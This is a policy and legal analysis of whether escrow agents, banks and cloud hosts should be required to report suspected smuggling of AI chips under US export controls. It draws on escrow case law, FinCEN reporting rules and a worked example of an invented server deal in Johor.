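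Some people think the controls themselves are a mistake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called them a failure because they pushed Chinese companies to build their own chips. That argument doesn't depend on his 2025 claim that there was no evidence of any diversion, which an op-ed in CyberScoop contrasts with charges that prosecutors brought against six men within three weeks in 2026. High estimates of smuggling strengthen the argument. If a third of China's computing power is contraband, American companies have given up sales and Chinese laboratories have got many of the chips anyway. The US government has moved partway towards this view, since BIS's January 2026 policy allows it to license some advanced chips for China.

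The reply is that imperfect controls can still slow a military programme, and Costello found that they had caused friction and shortages. But a reporting duty can't be worth more than the rule it helps to enforce. Someone who rejects the chip controls should also reject a duty to report breaches of them, but could still want hosts to report a customer designing a weapon. For those who accept the controls, the estimates support the harm premise best for large diversions. The Johor deal's 1,600 chips would be only about 0.24% of Epoch AI's median total.

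### Would heavier penalties do the job?

Some rough arithmetic shows why penalties struggle. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so servers bought for $60 million might bring a profit of $30 million to $60 million before expenses. Suppose a smuggler has one chance in four of being caught, and then loses the profit and pays a fine. In money terms the fine deters only if

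(probability of being caught × fine) > (probability of escape × profit).

If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine has to exceed three times the profit to deter smuggling, or between $90 million and $180 million. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, or $120 million in this case. That would be enough to deter a smuggler with the smaller profit margin but not one with the larger, and a shell company with no money wouldn't pay it at all. Prison is a better threat to individuals, but only if an American court can reach them, and the one completed sentence among the recent chip cases was a year and a day.

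If reports from intermediaries raised the chance of being caught to one in two, the fine would only have to match the profit. Improving detection is therefore more promising than raising fines. The one-in-four figure is probably too high, because Epoch AI's percentage includes smuggling noticed by anyone, including journalists, and most of that smuggling has not led to a conviction.

This doesn't yet show that intermediaries should do the detecting. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that third-party liability is very hard to justify, because a supporter has to show that it deters wrongdoing more cheaply than pursuing the wrongdoers directly. The obvious direct alternative here is to give BIS more money. CNAS calculates that smugglers likely made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, more than double the agency's annual enforcement budget of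 $55 million. CNAS also suggests that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China. If that worked and owners had to use it, intermediaries' suspicions about location would matter much less, though their knowledge of hidden owners and remote customers would matter about as much as before.

### What the authority would gain

Smuggling prosecutions such as the ALX case support the claim that intermediaries see things BIS does not. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes a similar point about hosts, whose billing and basic technical records can show how much computing power a customer has used and probably whether it was training a model. Authorities otherwise depend on what AI companies report about themselves. However, hosts can't tell what data went into a model without access to the customer's code and data.

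BIS could get some of this information by requiring every exporter to name the payer on a form. CNAS also proposes a notification for each export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. Suspicion-based reports would then mainly add information that these filings wouldn't capture, such as a buyer's refusal to say who owns the company that paid its deposit.

Even so, each intermediary may see too little to become suspicious, as with the escrow agent and the inspector in Johor. Tuch therefore proposes that gatekeepers on the same transaction share information with each other.

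Evidence on whether reports lead to useful action comes almost entirely from banking, and it is mixed. American Banker cites a FinCEN figure that more than 21% of FBI investigations draw on data filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on bank reporting. But an agent who looks up a suspect in that data has drawn on it even if the search made no difference. A post on Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a university blog, says that banks and other gatekeepers spend over $200 billion a year on controls against financial crime, and that the best available estimates suggest less than 1% of money laundering is detected. The post promotes a rival scheme, and estimates of undetected crime are always uncertain. Both figures could be accurate, since reports may help with cases investigators already have while having little effect on money laundering overall.

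Reporting may work better for chips than for money because chips take longer to move. A launderer can send funds through five countries in an afternoon, whereas 200 servers fill several lorries and have to wait at a port. But the delay helps only if somebody reads the report before the ship leaves. Bank compliance officers in *After FinCEN leak, banks want more help from regulators* complain that their reports vanish into a "black hole", and BIS has far fewer people to read reports than the agencies that use bank reports.

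The cost of a reporting duty depends on how much checking it requires. JPMorgan hired 8,000 people in a single year to improve its compliance with money-laundering law, according to Gadinis, and a fifth of Dutch bank staff work only on such compliance, according to the Leiden paper. There are far fewer large chip deals than bank payments. To use invented figures, if checking each deal cost an intermediary $5,000, checking 10,000 deals would cost $50 million. If payer mismatches then led to reports on 120 diverted deals, as in the earlier example, each would have cost about $417,000 to find, or 0.7% of the price of a deal the size of the one in Johor. If the authority stopped only one in four of those deals, the cost per stopped deal would be $1.7 million. That still looks affordable for large deals, but it would not be for the shipments C4ADS traced, which averaged about $268,000.

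### Objections and replies

**Clients will confide less.** Even honest clients have secrets, and they would be less willing to share them with a firm that has a duty to report. This objection is strongest for lawyers, whose advice depends on what clients tell them. An escrow agent gives no advice and mostly needs documents showing who owns the buyer, who is paying and when the servers will arrive, which it can require before taking the money. It would lose informal remarks, such as a director mentioning on the phone that the machines might "move on later", and these are some of the best evidence. Few smugglers would say this to an agent they knew had to report it, so the duty would cut off some of the information it is meant to collect. Keeping the reporting firm anonymous would not prevent that if everyone knows the duty exists.

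**Smugglers will go elsewhere.** Kraakman raises this worry about wrongdoers who have other options. *Governing Through the Cloud* expects the same of AI developers, who could move to countries with weaker oversight, so it recommends that many countries adopt the rules together. In a chip sale, however, the buyer can't easily get equivalent chips from anyone but the American manufacturer. The manufacturer could refuse to use an escrow agent or inspector that has no duty to report, and BIS could make that a condition of the licence. Van Loo describes large firms that already police others this way. Unlike an auditor, which can lose a client it offends, a firm that controls access to a product can cut off a supplier or partner that misbehaves. This safeguard fails if someone inside the manufacturer is helping the buyer, as prosecutors allege happened at Super Micro.

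**Private firms become agents of the state.** A company that investigates its customers for the government has some of an official's power but little of the accountability. Van Loo warns that badly designed schemes create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", with little transparency and few chances for public comment. He answers in part that regulators already supervise many of the firms they enlist. For AI deals, a better answer is that the existing duty to refuse gives private firms more power than a duty to report would. An escrow agent that refuses a buyer judges the case alone, often without giving reasons, and the buyer cannot appeal. An agent that reports leaves the judgement to an authority whose formal decisions a buyer can usually challenge. This answer works only if the duty is limited to what intermediaries notice in their ordinary work. A duty to search customers'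 files would be much harder to defend.

**Firms will drop whole nationalities or regions.** There is good evidence for this objection, because banks have done it. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, the largest company sending money to Somalia, and Dahabshiil had to go to court to keep it open. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border and reported in 2018 that about 80% of them limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because such customers attracted extra regulatory scrutiny. An escrow agent could easily treat buyers in Malaysia, or directors with Chinese names, the same way, because the fee from one deal would seldom be worth the trouble.

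The usual reply is that penalties for serving bad customers cause this behaviour, and that a duty only to report them, with protection for those who do, should reduce it. That is partly right, since an agent that only has to file a two-page form has less reason to turn away a Malaysian buyer than one that faces a fine if the buyer proves to be a smuggler. But the border banks attributed their behaviour to scrutiny, which a reporting duty also brings. Red flags about conduct, such as an unexplained payer, do less damage than red flags about origin. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* credits American courts and legislators with a similar caution about collateral damage to innocent activity online. For chips, origin is hard to avoid, because under the controls the nationality of the buyer's ultimate parent determines whether the seller needs a licence.

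**Reports expose trade secrets.** A competitor can infer what a company plans to train from how many chips it is buying and when they will be running. But an authority needs little of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that non-confidential records can establish the type and size of a computing job, and a report on the Johor deposit would need only the parties' names, the sums and the reason for concern. Confidentiality rules offer limited protection. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,000 leaked suspicious activity reports. A company named in a leaked report cannot undo the disclosure, but keeping the report short limits the damage.

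**A report may incriminate the reporter.** Tuch raises this problem about immunity in securities law, and it applies here too. Suppose the escrow agent reports its suspicion and later releases the $12 million because the contract requires it. If the law protects only the act of reporting, a prosecutor could use the report as written proof that the agent had noticed a red flag, to show knowledge under General Prohibition 10. A cautious agent would therefore rather not report. If the law also protects the release, an agent can report every deal and stop checking any of them. Tuch supports a reporting duty despite this dilemma. A workable compromise might protect the agent for a short period after the report, during which the authority must tell it whether to hold or release the money.

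### Four alternatives

*Refusal without disclosure* is roughly what export law now requires of an intermediary that knows of a violation. It is quick and keeps the client's information confidential. But the smuggler learns from the refusal which part of the story failed, and the next escrow agent has to investigate without the first one's findings.

An intermediary could instead *tell only the counterparty*, which in Johor is the American manufacturer. The manufacturer holds the licence, knows the product and can stop the shipment. But it may be in a hurry to book the sale, or it may want an excuse to cancel because another customer is waiting. In the Janford case, the supplier was one of the accused.

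*Voluntary reporting* avoids most of the cost and produces fewer worthless reports, but smugglers will avoid the firms most willing to report. A firm that reports also bears the whole risk of losing the client or facing a lawsuit, while the benefit goes to the public. Reputation and fear of litigation might give firms enough reason to report anyway, but *Compliance Gatekeepers* finds that outside compliance advisers rarely face litigation even after colossal failures. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) draws a similarly sceptical lesson from the Super Micro indictment.

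Rewards could strengthen voluntary reporting. CNAS proposes paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission has paid out over $2.2 billion since 2011, at 10% to 30% of each penalty. CNAS infers that tips helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion. Rewards appeal more to a clerk at the escrow company than to the company itself. Because the reward depends on the penalty, a clerk who hopes for a larger reward also has some reason to wait until the servers have shipped before reporting.

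*A duty limited to grave harm* would spare honest buyers and overworked investigators. It would fail if "grave" referred to the chips' intended use, which an escrow agent does not know. It could work if the law defined grave harm by the number and type of chips, which appear on the invoice. A threshold of, say, 1,000 H100-equivalents would miss every shipment of the size C4ADS traced, but it would cover large purchases like those behind nine-tenths of the alleged volume in Epoch AI's list. Buyers would certainly try to avoid the threshold by splitting their orders, so the rule would have to add together purchases by connected companies.

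### A hard case

Suppose the escrow agent in Johor gets a vague answer when it asks about the Hong Kong company that paid the deposit. It now thinks there is a 30% chance that the servers will be diverted. The buyer's founders have put everything they own into the site. If the deal collapses, the bank will withdraw its loan and the buyer will fail, so a mistaken refusal would ruin honest people.

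The table compares the possible responses across 1,000 deals like this one, in which 300 buyers are smugglers and 700 are honest. All of its assumptions are invented, including that buyers who lose this deal can't find another agent.

| Response | Assumption | Diversions stopped, of 300 | Honest buyers ruined, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and tell nobody | Every deal collapses | 300 | 700 |
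| Tell only the manufacturer | It cancels 60% of diverted deals and 30% of honest ones | 180 | 210 |
| Report if the agent chooses | One agent in five reports, and the authority performs as in the next row | 30 | 7 |
| Report in confidence, as a duty | The authority stops half the diversions and wrongly ruins 5% of honest buyers | 150 | 35 |
| The same duty, with a slow authority | It stops 10% of diversions and ruins 5% of honest buyers | 30 | 35 |
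| The same duty, with automatic freezing | It stops 90% of diversions and ruins half the honest buyers | 270 | 350 |

Refusal ruins more than two honest companies for every diversion it stops. It would be defensible only if one diverted shipment of 1,600 older chips did more harm than ruining two or three such companies, and few people who have seen the national estimates would be confident of that. Telling the manufacturer works better in this example because the manufacturer can distinguish some honest buyers from smugglers, though it has no obligation to treat either fairly.

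A confidential report stops about four diversions for each honest company it ruins. Voluntary reporting has the same ratio but only a fifth of the effect, so it is better only if the burden of mandatory reporting on intermediaries outweighs the benefit of stopping another 120 diversions. A duty limited to large deals would give the same result here as a general one, because 1,600 H100s is above the threshold of 1,000.

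The agent should therefore report rather than refuse, provided that the authority can investigate promptly and without alerting the bank. An authority that is slow, or that freezes every deal reported to it, ruins honest companies more often than it stops diversions. In either case the agent should instead keep asking questions, perhaps by requesting the Hong Kong company's ownership records or calling the company's accountant. It cannot do so indefinitely, because the inspector's certificate may arrive on Thursday, and the contract will then require the agent to pay the manufacturer, whatever the agent suspects about the buyer.

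## Escrow agents: duties to the parties and the limits of neutrality

The escrow agent in Johor has to pay when the inspector's certificate arrives because the buyer and the manufacturer hired it to do so. The buyer was only four months old, so the manufacturer did not want to rely on its promise to pay. The buyer, in turn, wanted its servers running before it handed over $12 million. An agent that withheld the money whenever it felt uneasy would be of little use to either.

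### How an escrow works

The buyer and seller first agree on written instructions covering who pays in, what must happen before the agent pays out, and who gets the money if it doesn't happen. Once the agent accepts the instructions, all three have a contract. The buyer, or someone paying on its behalf, then sends the agent the money. The agent pays the seller once the required events, such as the arrival of a certificate, have occurred. If the deal falls through, the money normally goes back to whoever deposited it. If people make conflicting claims to the money, the agent can deposit it with a court and let a judge decide, a procedure called interpleader.

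The agent also acts for both sides. Under California law, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California explained in *Silverlake Park, LLC v. Stewart Title Guaranty Company* (2025), it owes each side a fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally in someone else's interest. Buyer and seller want different things, and no agent could be loyal to both about everything, so courts confine the duty to each side's instructions. The agent must follow those instructions strictly and with ordinary care, but it does not have to judge whether the deal is wise.

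### Must the agent pass on what it learns?

Escrow instructions seldom cover what an agent should do if it finds signs of fraud. American courts have given different answers, mostly in disputes over land.

In *Lee v. Title Ins. & Trust Co.* (1968), the buyers of a property in Stockton sued the escrow holder, alleging that it knew others were defrauding them and that a $135,000 deed of trust on the property secured a loan of only $100,000, but didn't tell them. The case had not reached trial, so the California Court of Appeal had to assume the allegations were true, but it still found for the escrow holder. The judges thought that prudent people would stop acting as escrow holders if they had a duty to report fraud, because the victim could sue them for concealing a true report and everybody could sue them for interfering with the deal if they passed on a false one. The buyers had not accused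 the escrow holder of joining in the fraud or mishandling its instructions, so the decision doesn't protect an agent that does either.

Arizona requires more of escrow agents. In *Burkons v. Ticor Title Ins. Co. of Cal*, Vice Chief Justice Feldman (1991) held that an agent must disclose facts that a reasonable escrow agent would see as evidence of fraud on a party to the escrow. Earl Burkons had sued Ticor, the title company that handled his sale of some land, and one of his complaints was that it had failed to disclose a fraud it knew about (vLex, *Burkons v. Ticor Title Ins. Co. of California*).

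The companion case, *Manley v. Ticor Title Insurance* (Feldman, 1991), had the same outcome and gives an example of such facts. Henry and Donna Manley sold a house and bar for $500,000 to a buyer called Pyramid, which was to pay most of the price over five years. They agreed that another lender could be repaid before them if Pyramid defaulted, understanding that Pyramid would use that lender's money to build a restaurant and apartments. Ticor's escrow officer, Joyce Yancy, found out that Pyramid meant to use the loan for the down payment instead. That would leave the property with more debt than it could support. Ticor had an internal policy against handling such deals because of the risk of fraud, but Yancy's supervisor told her to go ahead. Pyramid stopped paying after eight months.

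Feldman ruled that a jury could find that Yancy had enough evidence of fraud to have a duty to disclose it. She had told the Manleys' estate agent, but he was also working for Pyramid. If she knew enough to realise that he wouldn't pass her warning on, telling him did not fulfil that duty. For a chip deal, this suggests that an escrow agent with doubts about a buyer should not report them to the salesman whose commission depends on the order.

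Later Arizona decisions have kept the duty narrow. O'Donnell and Wu (2025), in *The Docket*, describe a 2024 appeal in which the court held that agents must disclose the facts behind a suspicion of fraud but need not investigate whether the suspicion is right. This partly addresses the concern in *Lee*, because an agent can report what it has seen without accusing anyone.

In *Schoepe v. Zions First Nat. Bank* (Winder, 1990), a federal judge predicting how Utah's courts would rule thought that an escrow agent's fiduciary duty should include disclosing known fraud, and material facts that it learns while acting as escrow agent. The bank was collecting a mining company's instalments for the seller of a mine, and separately lent the company $2.3 million. The seller, unaware of the loans, agreed to smaller payments in the short term, and the company later stopped paying. The bank won because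 nobody alleged fraud and it had learned of the loans through its lending business. If one bank both lent the $48 million in Johor and held the deposit, this reasoning would let its escrow staff withhold what the loan officers knew.

The Utah Court of Appeals has since held that a title company has no duty to stop a fraud, but left open whether it must disclose one. Parsons Behle, a law firm, therefore advises agents to include in their escrow agreements a right to withdraw "for any or no reason, without explanation". This protects the agent, but the victim learns nothing more about the fraud.

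Texas may impose the broadest duty on escrow agents. According to McGlinchey's *Escrow Officers*, an agent there owes the parties loyalty, full disclosure and a high degree of care in conserving the money. In the leading case, a seller asked a title company to pay $41,450.82 of the proceeds to the mortgage broker, and the company did not tell the lender. When the loan turned out to be fraudulent, the company argued that it had to disclose only fraud it actually knew about. The appeals court rejected that limit but left the exact rule to the Texas Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

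### How far California has moved

California courts have qualified *Lee* without abandoning it. Winder quotes decisions from 1974 and 1989 that require an escrow agent to pass on material facts it learns during the escrow, particularly when it knows a party is relying on it for protection regarding those facts. Another line of cases, beginning in the 1970s, requires the agent to take sensible precautions before following instructions that look wrong or contradict each other. But the state's supreme court held in 2002 that escrow holders have no general duty to police their depositors' affairs and generally owe no duties to outsiders.

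The November 2025 ruling against Stewart, one of the largest American escrow companies, goes furthest. In 2015 the Dromy family wired Stewart more than $13 million as an investment in the purchase of 17 hotels. The purchase contract allowed Stewart to release only $400,000 before the sale closed. But the seller, the buyer and a family friend, Rone Oren, secretly turned the deal into a sale of shares in the companies that owned the hotels, and repeatedly instructed Stewart to pay out the money. Some of it went to Oren's companies.

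Stewart's escrow officer, Sandy Hale, had more than 50 years' experience. When a colleague remarked that it sounded like a real deal, she replied "pretty strange if you ask me". Three days later she released another $3.2 million. She released the last $2.2 million or so on 22 April. She admitted at trial that she knew at the time that no closing was possible.

Judge Steve Kim held that Stewart owed the Dromys no fiduciary duty, because they had not signed the contract or given Stewart any instructions. He held that it did owe them a duty of reasonable care. Under that duty, he said, an agent with a well-founded suspicion of fraud should stop paying out, even without clear evidence. It should then ask reasonable questions about who has authority to give instructions and whether the deal has changed. If the answers reveal rival claims to the money, it should turn the money over to a court.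 Kim found the Dromys equally at fault for checking almost nothing, and halved their damages. He put their net loss at roughly $12.9 million, so Stewart would owe about $6.4 million before interest.

The ruling resolves the dilemma in *Lee* better than silence or disclosure does. An agent that pauses and asks can usually undo the harm from a delay if its suspicion proves wrong, but it may never recover money it has paid out. Kim also stressed that the agent isn't a detective, and he did not require it to tell any authority what it found. However, a federal trial judge's reading of state law doesn't bind California's courts, and few escrow officers will see as many warning signs as Hale did.

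### When neither party objects

All of these duties protect someone the fraud would cheat. Arizona has extended the idea a little. Osborn Maledon (2008) reports that an agent owed duties to a person whose home others had used to secure a loan without that person's knowledge. Even in that case, the escrow instructions named the victim. When chips go to a forbidden military user, the injured party is the public, and the escrow instructions don't mention it.

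Some diversions do have a victim among the parties. If the buyer in Johor lied about having Malaysian owners, it deceived the manufacturer and may have exposed it to an investigation. An agent in Arizona that saw evidence of the lie might well have to tell the manufacturer, although a court could decide that a manufacturer that was paid in full was not defrauded. The lender's loss is clearer, since its collateral may be on the way to Shanghai. But the agent may owe the lender little if the lender never gave it instructions.

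The case law doesn't help when the seller is content too, either because it doesn't care where the servers go or because one of its managers is helping the buyer. Hale's conduct shows how much depends on whether a party objects. In March 2015 one of the parties told her to ignore an instruction to release $1.5 million, and she immediately held the money until he withdrew his objection the next day. In April no party objected, and she paid. If a diversion suits both the buyer and the seller, neither will object at any stage.

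In Johor, Kim's ruling would require the agent to consider the interests of the Hong Kong firm that sent the deposit, because that firm was the outside payer. The agent could sensibly start by asking the firm what its interest is. But if the firm replied that it was happy for the agent to pay the manufacturer, the agent would have satisfied its duty to the firm and would know little more about where the servers were going.

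An agent that reported to BIS on its own initiative would face the problem the judges described in *Lee*, since the buyer could sue it for breach of confidence. This risk is a reason to impose a reporting duty by statute rather than for agents to stay silent, because a legislature can attach a safe harbour to the duty, which a court deciding a private dispute cannot do.

### Reporting home purchases to the Treasury

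The United States has come close to imposing such a duty on escrow agents who handle house sales. FinCEN's residential real estate rule, which took effect on 1 March 2026, required a report on any non-exempt, "non-financed" transfer of a US home to a company or trust, according to Mondaq's *What Is Going On With FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rule?*. Katten's *Federal District Court Vacates FinCEN's Final Residential Real Estate Rule* (2026) explains that "non-financed" covers both cash purchases and purchases funded by private lenders that do not have to file suspicious activity reports. The rule applied at any price, whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing.

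Several professionals work on a house sale, and FinCEN wanted one report from them, not five. It therefore ranked seven functions and made whoever performed the highest one responsible:

1. acting as the closing or settlement agent named on the closing statement
2. preparing the closing statement
3. filing the deed with the land registry
4. underwriting the buyer's title insurance
5. paying out the largest share of the money, including from escrow
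6. evaluating the title
7. preparing the deed

The professionals could also agree in writing that another of them would file. The form had 111 fields, including some identifying the people who ultimately owned the buyer. The filer could rely on information from others unless it knew of facts that cast doubt on it, but it needed the buyer's written certification of the ownership information.

The rule had been in force for less than three weeks when a federal court in Texas set it aside nationwide on 19 March. FinCEN had relied on its power to require reports of suspicious transactions, but Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Residential Real Estate Rulemaking Vacated* reports that the court saw no proof that home purchases of this kind were suspicious as a category. FinCEN also cited a power to require businesses to maintain procedures. National Law Review's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of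 Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* quotes the court as saying that this reading "smuggles expansive reporting authority" into a provision about something else. Katten notes that courts in Florida and another part of Texas had reached different conclusions. FinCEN appealed on 11 May 2026. Nobody has to file reports while the order stands, and FinCEN has said it won't later require them for sales made during that time.

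The ruling concerns the Bank Secrecy Act, so it would not directly prevent BIS from collecting reports under export-control law. BIS already requires monthly reports from some sellers to Malaysia. But an escrow agent does not export anything, so a court might well ask whether Congress had authorised BIS to demand reports from it. A clear statute would therefore be safer than a regulation.

Cost need not be an obstacle to reporting chip deals. According to Mondaq's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*, FinCEN expected the real estate rule to produce more than 800,000 reports a year at a total cost of about $500 million, or around $600 each. Even a report that cost ten times as much would add only about 0.01% to the cost of a $60 million deal.

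The reporting deadline would have to be shorter. The filer for a house sale had until the end of the calendar month after the month of closing, or 30 days after closing if that was later, so a report on a sale that closed on 1 March would have been due on 30 April. Servers, unlike a house, could have been moved across two borders by then.

The ranking suits routine reports, where a second copy adds nothing. It would work badly when a suspicion depends on combining facts held by different parties, such as the strange payer and the missing power supply in Johor. If only the higher-ranked party had to report, the authority would learn only one of those facts.

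### When an escrow business already has to report

Under existing law, a bank that runs an escrow account must file SARs because it is a bank. Other escrow businesses must file them if they count as money transmitters, which FinCEN's regulations define as businesses that accept funds from one person and transmit them to another person or place. Every escrow agent does that, but the regulations exempt a business that moves money only as an integral part of providing some other service.

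In 2014 FinCEN applied this exemption to a company that managed internet sales and held the buyer's payment until the goods arrived, because FinCEN regarded the payments as part of managing the sale. An independent agent that holds the Johor deposit, checks the inspector's certificate and then pays the manufacturer would probably be exempt for the same reason. If the agent also offered to forward customers' money to unrelated suppliers, it would look much more like a money transmitter, which must register with FinCEN and report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more.

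So whether anyone must report the Hong Kong payment may depend on whether the parties chose a bank or a specialist escrow company, which gives smugglers a reason to choose the specialist.

### Software and model weights

An escrow agent can hold code instead of money. When a business depends on a supplier's software, the supplier may deposit the source code, the human-readable version that programmers need to repair the software, with an agent. The agent releases it to the customer if an event listed in the escrow agreement occurs, such as the supplier going bankrupt or no longer maintaining the software. A model developer can deposit model weights in the same way to protect a company that has built its products on the model.

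The customer typically first sends the agent a written request saying, for example, that the supplier has become insolvent. The agent forwards the request to the supplier, which has a fixed period, often about ten working days, to object. If it objects, the agent keeps the deposit until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent usually releases the deposit.

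Treating silence as consent makes this procedure open to abuse. A thief who wanted the weights could trick the agent into changing the supplier's contact address, then pose as the customer and claim that the supplier is insolvent. The agent's warning would never reach the supplier. The agent can check public court records for the insolvency, and it knows whether the supplier's address changed recently, whether the customer has new owners and where the customer wants the files sent. It should call the supplier on the number in the original contract before it releases anything. The agent has even more reason to hesitate over weights than over money, because a customer can copy weights within hours and no court order will reliably recover every copy.

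The existing case law fits this theft fairly well, since the victim is a party to the escrow and the agent can warn it. It doesn't fit a request that the supplier supports, because the agent has nobody to warn if, for example, the supplier and the customer jointly instruct it to send the weights to a laboratory that works for a foreign military. Since BIS has dropped its specific control on model weights, the agent would have to work out whether a general rule on forbidden users or uses applied. It is unlikely to know enough about the laboratory to do that, so a reporting duty for weights should start from facts the agent can see, such as a recipient on a government list of restricted parties or a false claim of insolvency.

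### A reporting clause for the Johor deal

Until a statute exists, the parties can write a duty into the escrow contract. An outline for the invented deal might read as follows.

1. *Trigger.* The agent must report if it has reason to suspect that the servers will go to a user or place that the export licence does not cover, and nobody has given it a documented explanation within three working days of its asking. It need not investigate further.
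2. *Recipient.* The agent reports to BIS's enforcement office. It does not tell the buyer, the payer or the manufacturer while the freeze lasts.
3. *Freeze.* The agent may hold the deposit for up to 15 working days to check any document, without giving a reason. The manufacturer may not ship until the agent confirms that it has accepted the deposit.
4. *Indemnity.* The buyer and the manufacturer will cover the agent's losses and legal costs from any report or freeze it makes in good faith.
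5. *Court.* If the agent still has serious doubts when the freeze ends, or if anyone else claims the money, it may deposit the money with a named court and withdraw.

The third term matters most. A freeze after the servers had reached Johor would leave an honest manufacturer without its $12 million and wouldn't stop a smuggler who already had the machines. If the manufacturer has to wait for the agent's confirmation before shipping, the agent can ask about the Hong Kong firm while the servers are still in the United States. Because the agent is allowed to freeze the deposit to check any document, a delay doesn't reveal that the agent has made a report.

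The secrecy in the second term conflicts with the case law. In Arizona an agent may have to tell a defrauded manufacturer what it knows, so the manufacturer would have to agree in advance to wait for that information. That agreement might not be enforceable in Texas, where the appeal court in the mortgage case was unwilling to let contracts reduce a fiduciary's duty to disclose. The parties should therefore choose the governing law carefully.

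Courts enforce indemnities for escrow agents. In the 2024 Arizona case that O'Donnell and Wu describe, the judges held that they had no discretion to refuse legal fees under such a clause. But an indemnity from a four-month-old company may be worthless, so the agent should rely mainly on the manufacturer's indemnity or ask for a cash reserve. The clause binds only those who sign it, so the Hong Kong firm could still sue, as the Dromys' company did. The agent should therefore refuse the deposit until the firm has signed and named its owners. If the firm won't, its refusal is a reason to report.

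The last term may not work, because interpleader is for rival claims to money, and when a diversion suits both sides there may be only one claim. BIS isn't claiming the $12 million, so a judge might simply tell the agent to follow the escrow instructions. A lawsuit is also usually public and would alert the buyer. The agent would do better to ask the court to declare whether it may lawfully pay, and for permission to file the evidence under seal.

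A private contract cannot make BIS answer within 15 working days. If BIS doesn't answer, the agent must again rely on its own judgement. A 30% chance of diversion would probably not excuse the agent from paying, but further evidence, such as a missing power supply, could give it the knowledge that makes payment unlawful.

The agent must also be willing to use the clause. If it ignores an obvious red flag, the buyer won't complain, and a manufacturer that has been paid may not either. The bank would complain, because its $48 million depends on the servers staying in Johor, so the contract should give the bank the right to enforce the clause.

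## Banks: confidential reports to the state

The bank in the Johor deal may already have the reporting duty that the escrow agent lacks. If the bank is in the United States, it must file suspicious activity reports (SARs) regardless of the loan contract's terms. The duty also applies to US branches of foreign banks, but not to a bank's office in Kuala Lumpur.

### From alert to report

Suppose the bank charges an arrangement fee of 1% of the loan, or $480,000, and the fee arrives on 1 June from the same Hong Kong trading firm that paid the escrow deposit. The bank has not yet advanced the $48 million, and the servers are due to leave Los Angeles on 22 June. The bank's monitoring software flags the payment because the firm is not named in the loan application and the borrower is only four months old.

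US rules require a bank to identify every person who owns at least 25% of a corporate borrower, and one person who runs it. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule* explains that the bank must check that these people are who they claim to be, but can take the customer's word on what they own unless it learns of facts that cast doubt on this. If five stand-ins each held 20%, the bank would have no owner to record. The ownership form also lists only individuals, while the chip controls depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so even a truthful form may not show whether BIS would object.

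FinCEN relaxed these checks in February 2026. A bank no longer has to repeat them whenever a customer opens another account, but must still do so if new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers. In November, FinCEN proposed amending the rule to include this change. A large payment from a stranger is probably such a fact, so the loan officer asks the borrower about the Hong Kong firm. On 5 June the borrower replies that the firm is an investor and refuses to name its owners.

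The bank now probably has reason to suspect a crime. It must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, as FinCEN (2025) restated in an FAQ. That threshold hardly matters for chip deals, since the arrangement fee alone is 96 times as large. The rule also covers attempted transactions, so turning down the loan would not remove the duty to report it.

The deadline matters much more. A bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, and another 30 if it can't identify a suspect. Counting from 5 June, the bank in this example must file by 5 July, so a report filed on time could still come 13 days after the servers leave Los Angeles, too late to stop them.

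Under the version of the rules published by FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, a bank must immediately telephone law enforcement about a violation that needs immediate attention, such as one that is still going on, and then file the report as usual. A suspected smuggling plan with a shipping date 17 days away arguably qualifies. The bank should call BIS's enforcement office on 5 June, because officials might not read its report before the 22nd.

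The SAR form has boxes for names, dates and amounts, and a free-text narrative in which the bank explains its suspicion. A useful narrative for this case could be short:

> A Malaysian company formed four months ago has applied to a bank for a $48 million loan to buy 200 AI servers. On 1 June, a Hong Kong trading firm not named in the application paid the company's $480,000 fee. On 5 June, the company said the firm was an investor but refused to say who owns it. The servers are due to leave Los Angeles for Johor on 22 June. The bank has not yet paid out the loan.

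The last two sentences are the most useful to an investigator because they show that there is still something to stop. The narrative should also say that the firm may really be an investor.

The bank must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years after filing. If the Hong Kong firm then makes the loan repayments, the bank may need to report again. Under FinCEN's 2025 answers, a bank can cover each further 90 days of suspicious activity in one report, so the second report would be due 150 days after the first detection. The bank doesn't have to follow this timetable or separately review every customer it has reported if its ordinary monitoring is good enough to catch continuing activity.

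The same answers confirm that a bank need not document a decision not to file. This saves work on the many alerts with innocent explanations, but in a chip case the bank could lose evidence. If an analyst accepts the investor story in June without writing down why, a colleague who learns in December that the site has no power may not realise the bank already had one red flag. A bank that lends against chips should still keep a short note of why it did not file.

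In April, FinCEN (2026) also proposed letting banks put more resources into higher-risk customers and fewer into lower-risk ones. Under the proposal, supervisors would generally reserve significant action against banks with a properly established programme for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* notes that the proposal does not change the SAR requirements. A bank could then examine its few chip buyers more closely, but it would also be less likely to face significant action for missing one of them.

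### What the bank may tell the customer

The Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to show a customer a suspicious activity report (SAR) or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. Banks had asked their regulators how much they could tell a customer while investigating a suspicious payment. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which FinCEN and four other agencies issued on 2 September, states that the ban does not cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents.

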